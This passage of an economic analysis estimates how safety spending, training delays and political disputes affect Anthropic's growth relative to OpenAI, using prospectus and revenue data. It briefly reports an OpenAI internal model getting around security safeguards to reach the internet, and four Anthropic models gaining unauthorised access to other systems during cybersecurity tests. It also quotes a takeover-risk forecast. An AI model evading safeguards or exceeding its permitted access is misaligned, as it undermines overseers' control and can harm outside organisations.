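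With the later filters, these three items come to a little under 1% of revenue. That figure excludes the existing safety researchers, the computers they use, and the contracts that Anthropic turns down. Including those, a total of 2% is plausible, but 5% would not be surprising. Some of that spending pays for itself or matches what rivals spend, so it doesn't belong in the cost gap.

The safety passages that commentators have picked out from Anthropic's October prospectus, the document it published for investors before selling shares, describe risks but do not give the cost of safety work. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes a warning that models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness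 to accept real costs for safety, presumably to reassure investors.

Those investors could not easily force Anthropic to cut the costs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters. Unhappy investors can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones.

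### The price of a delay

Delay is harder to price, but it probably costs more. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial". A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the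 whole industry did.

Both companies acknowledge that delays hurt their competitive position, but neither seems to have published a figure for how much. We can estimate an upper limit by assuming that a delay postpones all of a company's future revenue by the same length of time. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, a six-week delay would leave revenue 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. A growth gap of 0.02 per year would take almost nine years to reduce revenue by as much.

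OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and its revenue was growing by about 50% a quarter, so the same calculation gives a loss of about 5%. The contest between the two companies depends on the difference between their losses. If both delays had their full effect, Anthropic would be about 12% smaller relative to OpenAI than if neither had paused.

The true losses are probably much smaller. Both companies kept selling their existing models, and much of their growth comes from customers finding new uses for them. Anthropic is also so short of computing power that it rented $5.0 billion worth at short notice in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A delay can free computers to serve customers, so it may even save money for a while.

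Whether delays recur matters more than how long each one lasts. If a careful firm lost six weeks every year and its rivals lost none, the growth gap would be as much as 0.18 a year at Anthropic's recent growth rate, close to the gap of 0.2 that mostly decided the outcome in our random-walk calculations. A delay reduces revenue less when growth is slower. For a company growing 30% a year, losing six weeks reduces revenue by only about 3%.

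Anthropic has adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. If the company trained one such model a year and the wait delayed everything else by 14 days, the growth gap would be about 0.06. But the effect should be well below that, because Anthropic can still sell the model and do research without it during the wait.

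Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He also wants laws that would impose some of these costs on everyone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) lists mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on training models whose safeguards have not kept up. OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared safety standards. Such rules could keep the cost of safety high but nearly eliminate the cost gap between firms.

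### How far revenues have moved

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It gives Anthropic's figures and the combined totals, so we can find most of OpenAI's figures by subtraction.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's | Logarithm of that ratio |
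|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | about $6 billion | 0.17 | −1.8 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Summer 2026 | $65 billion | about $40 billion | 1.6 | 0.49 |

The logarithm of the ratio rose by about 1.3 between the end of 2025 and July 2026. A growth gap of 0.05 a year would have moved it by 0.03 in those seven months and would take about 27 years to produce the same rise. A gap of 0.02 would take 67 years.

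OpenAI's revenue nearly doubled over the same period, but Anthropic's grew sevenfold. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's then barely changed. Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, a ratio of 1.7.

Anthropic's own growth has been just as uneven. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Logarithmic growth differed by 0.51 between the two quarters. A growth gap of 0.02 a year lowers logarithmic growth by 0.005 a quarter, about a hundredth of that difference.

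These swings involve many customers at once. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold. Many of them seem to have responded to the same improvements in the same few models, so their decisions were hardly independent.

Customer numbers have been steadier than revenue. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports spending data on more than 70,000 American organisations from Ramp, an expense-management company. In May, 41% of them paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI. By July the shares were almost 44% and around 40%, but OpenAI then began to grow faster. Kitson adds that companies regularly switch supplier when a new model comes out, yet these shares moved by only a few percentage points while revenues changed enormously. This is probably because most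 of the change in revenue came from how much each customer spent.

### Losses and reserves

When firms pay for growth out of profit, a small extra cost can slow growth considerably. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had an operating profit in the third quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Pejic says OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large, which implies about $13.6 billion, though the two companies' accounting differs.

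A safety cost of 2% of revenue would have been about $340 million for Anthropic in that quarter, less than several of its other costs. The company recorded $2.0 billion in charges, or 12% of revenue, for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

Renting computers at short notice may also have cost Anthropic more than three times our 2% for safety work. According to Mills, Anthropic admits that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. If short-term rental costs 30% more than a long-term contract, the company overpaid by about $1.2 billion in three months, or 7% of revenue.

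Excluding donations and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit, with an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. A 2% cost gap would matter at that margin, because it would take more than an eighth of the profit. But Anthropic's growth hardly depends on one quarter's profit, because it has so much outside money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its stock market debut raised more.

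Anthropic has committed $895 billion to computing, with $70 billion due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can cut their spending quickly. If Anthropic's revenue fell by half for a year, it would lose about $34 billion in sales. At its current size, a safety cost of 2% of revenue would take 25 years to reach that total.

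OpenAI is still private, and no comparable figure for its reserves is available. A safety cost of 2% of its roughly $40 billion annual revenue would be $800 million, while its operating losses are running at more than $50 billion a year. If investors stopped funding those losses, cutting the safety budget would make its reserves last less than a week longer for each year they would otherwise have lasted.

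### Sorting the shocks

Not all these swings are luck, and some may result from safety policy. To separate selection from drift, we have to ask whether being careful made a firm more likely to suffer or benefit from a particular shock.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is mostly a case of selection. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a district court ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September, a divided appeals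 court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

A company with no such restrictions would not have had this dispute. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's further warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety.

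Luck still affects when a dispute like this happens and how much damage it does. Another president might have ignored Anthropic's restrictions, and other judges might have overturned the designation. The average cost of such a shock counts as selection, and the variation around that average counts as drift.

Suppose being careful gives a firm a 10% chance each year of a political dispute that costs it a fifth of its revenue. This lowers its average log growth by 0.022 a year. Rare disputes could therefore create a growth gap as large as the one we have been using, even if safety work itself cost nothing. In nine years out of ten, the firm's accounts would show no sign of this effect.

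The accounts do not show what the actual dispute cost Anthropic either. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which included Trump's order. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, notes that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February. The share price in its November offering implied a valuation of $1.5 trillion. We cannot observe how Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, which may have slowed its growth or helped it through publicity.

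OpenAI's September pause is harder to classify. A company whose model has escaped its restrictions has selfish reasons to stop and investigate, so even a careless firm might have paused for a few days. Only the time beyond that belongs in the cost gap. Anthropic's delay is a clearer case of voluntary caution because no incident forced it. Accidents can also hurt careful firms. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

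Anthropic's data policy is another unclear case. In August, Kitson reported that the company's Fable model was struggling partly because of its price and partly because of strict terms on data storage. Anthropic had told users that it would keep their data for 30 days. The customers lost over these terms count toward the cost gap from being careful only if Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse and its rivals do not.

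Most of the other large swings seem to have causes unrelated to safety budgets, such as the shortage of computing power, rivals' price cuts, and OpenAI's decision to focus on consumers while Anthropic sold to businesses. Pejic considers that decision OpenAI's key mistake.

### Better products are not luck

The biggest swing, Anthropic's rise past OpenAI, was probably due in large part to AI coding agents. You and Bye suggest these agents reached a critical level of ability around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic may have had lucky timing, but it also built a product that programmers wanted.

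Either bad luck or bad decisions can hurt a firm more than a few percentage points of extra cost. Which one is responsible matters a great deal for predictions, because luck is as likely to reverse as to continue, whereas a company that makes better products this year has a good chance of doing so next year. A careful firm that is worse at building products therefore cannot rely on luck to catch up.

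Carefulness may also help a firm attract skilled people. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If he is right, safety spending helps Anthropic hire the people who improve its product, and part of its rise is selection in favour of a careful firm. But Amodei is not neutral, and a company could attract the same people with higher pay or more interesting work.

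He also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says rivals then become much more interested in that practice. If they adopt it, Anthropic loses some of its hiring advantage, but the cost gap also shrinks.

### A sample of one pair

These revenues give us only two changes in their ratio. If we treat both changes as random movements around zero, the yearly noise in the difference between the companies' growth (σ) is about 1.4. If we instead assume Anthropic had a steady advantage, the remaining noise is about 0.8. Both estimates are well above the 0.5 in our earlier examples, but the second is very uncertain, with a 95% range from under 0.4 to about 26.

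Even the low end of that range is large compared with a small growth gap. With a σ of 0.4 and a growth gap of 0.02, the accumulated gap would take 400 years to equal the noise. With a gap of 0.18 from repeated delays, it would take only about five years. The figures are therefore some help in judging the effect of small running costs, but very little help in judging whether a firm could survive stopping for six weeks every year.

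Choosing Anthropic and OpenAI probably exaggerates the noise, because they attract attention for how quickly one overtook the other. Anthropic also began 2025 with only $1 billion in annualised revenue, and small companies can multiply their sales in a way that large ones cannot. We cannot check the result against the other frontier firms, because Google sells much of its AI in larger packages and there are no comparable figures for Meta, SpaceX or Moonshot AI.

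Differences in accounting matter little if they stay constant. If one company always counts 10% more of its sales as revenue than the other would, the revenue ratio is too high by the same factor every year, so changes in its logarithm are still correct. A change in either company's method would distort them.

### Three years or thirty

Some researchers think the important events will happen soon. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Anthropic also told investors in its amended prospectus that AI might "imminently" speed up the company's research enough to meet its definition of dramatic acceleration.

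If Christiano is right about the timing, a small cost gap has almost no time to compound. The table shows a careful firm that starts level with one rival. The gap of 0.18 represents a six-week delay every year that has its full effect on revenue.

| Growth gap (δ) | Typical size relative to the rival after three years | Chance of being ahead if σ is 0.5 | Chance of being ahead if σ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
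| 0.02 | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 43% | 46% |
| 0.18 | 58% | 27% | 35% |

However, revenue may be the wrong measure over so short a period. If AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors, a company that is six weeks ahead could use those weeks to extend its lead. The contest would then resemble the winner-take-all races, where even a slight difference in speed was decisive. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. Over a short horizon, running costs therefore matter less and delays may matter more.

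Over a longer period, the balance could shift the other way. You and Bye describe a scenario in which revenue growth slows from threefold a year to perhaps 20% or 30%, as it has for older technology companies. A six-week delay would then do little harm. Growth would probably also become steadier, and running costs would have more time to accumulate. If σ fell to 0.3, a growth gap of 0.05 would equal the noise after 36 years, instead of 256 if σ stayed at 0.8.
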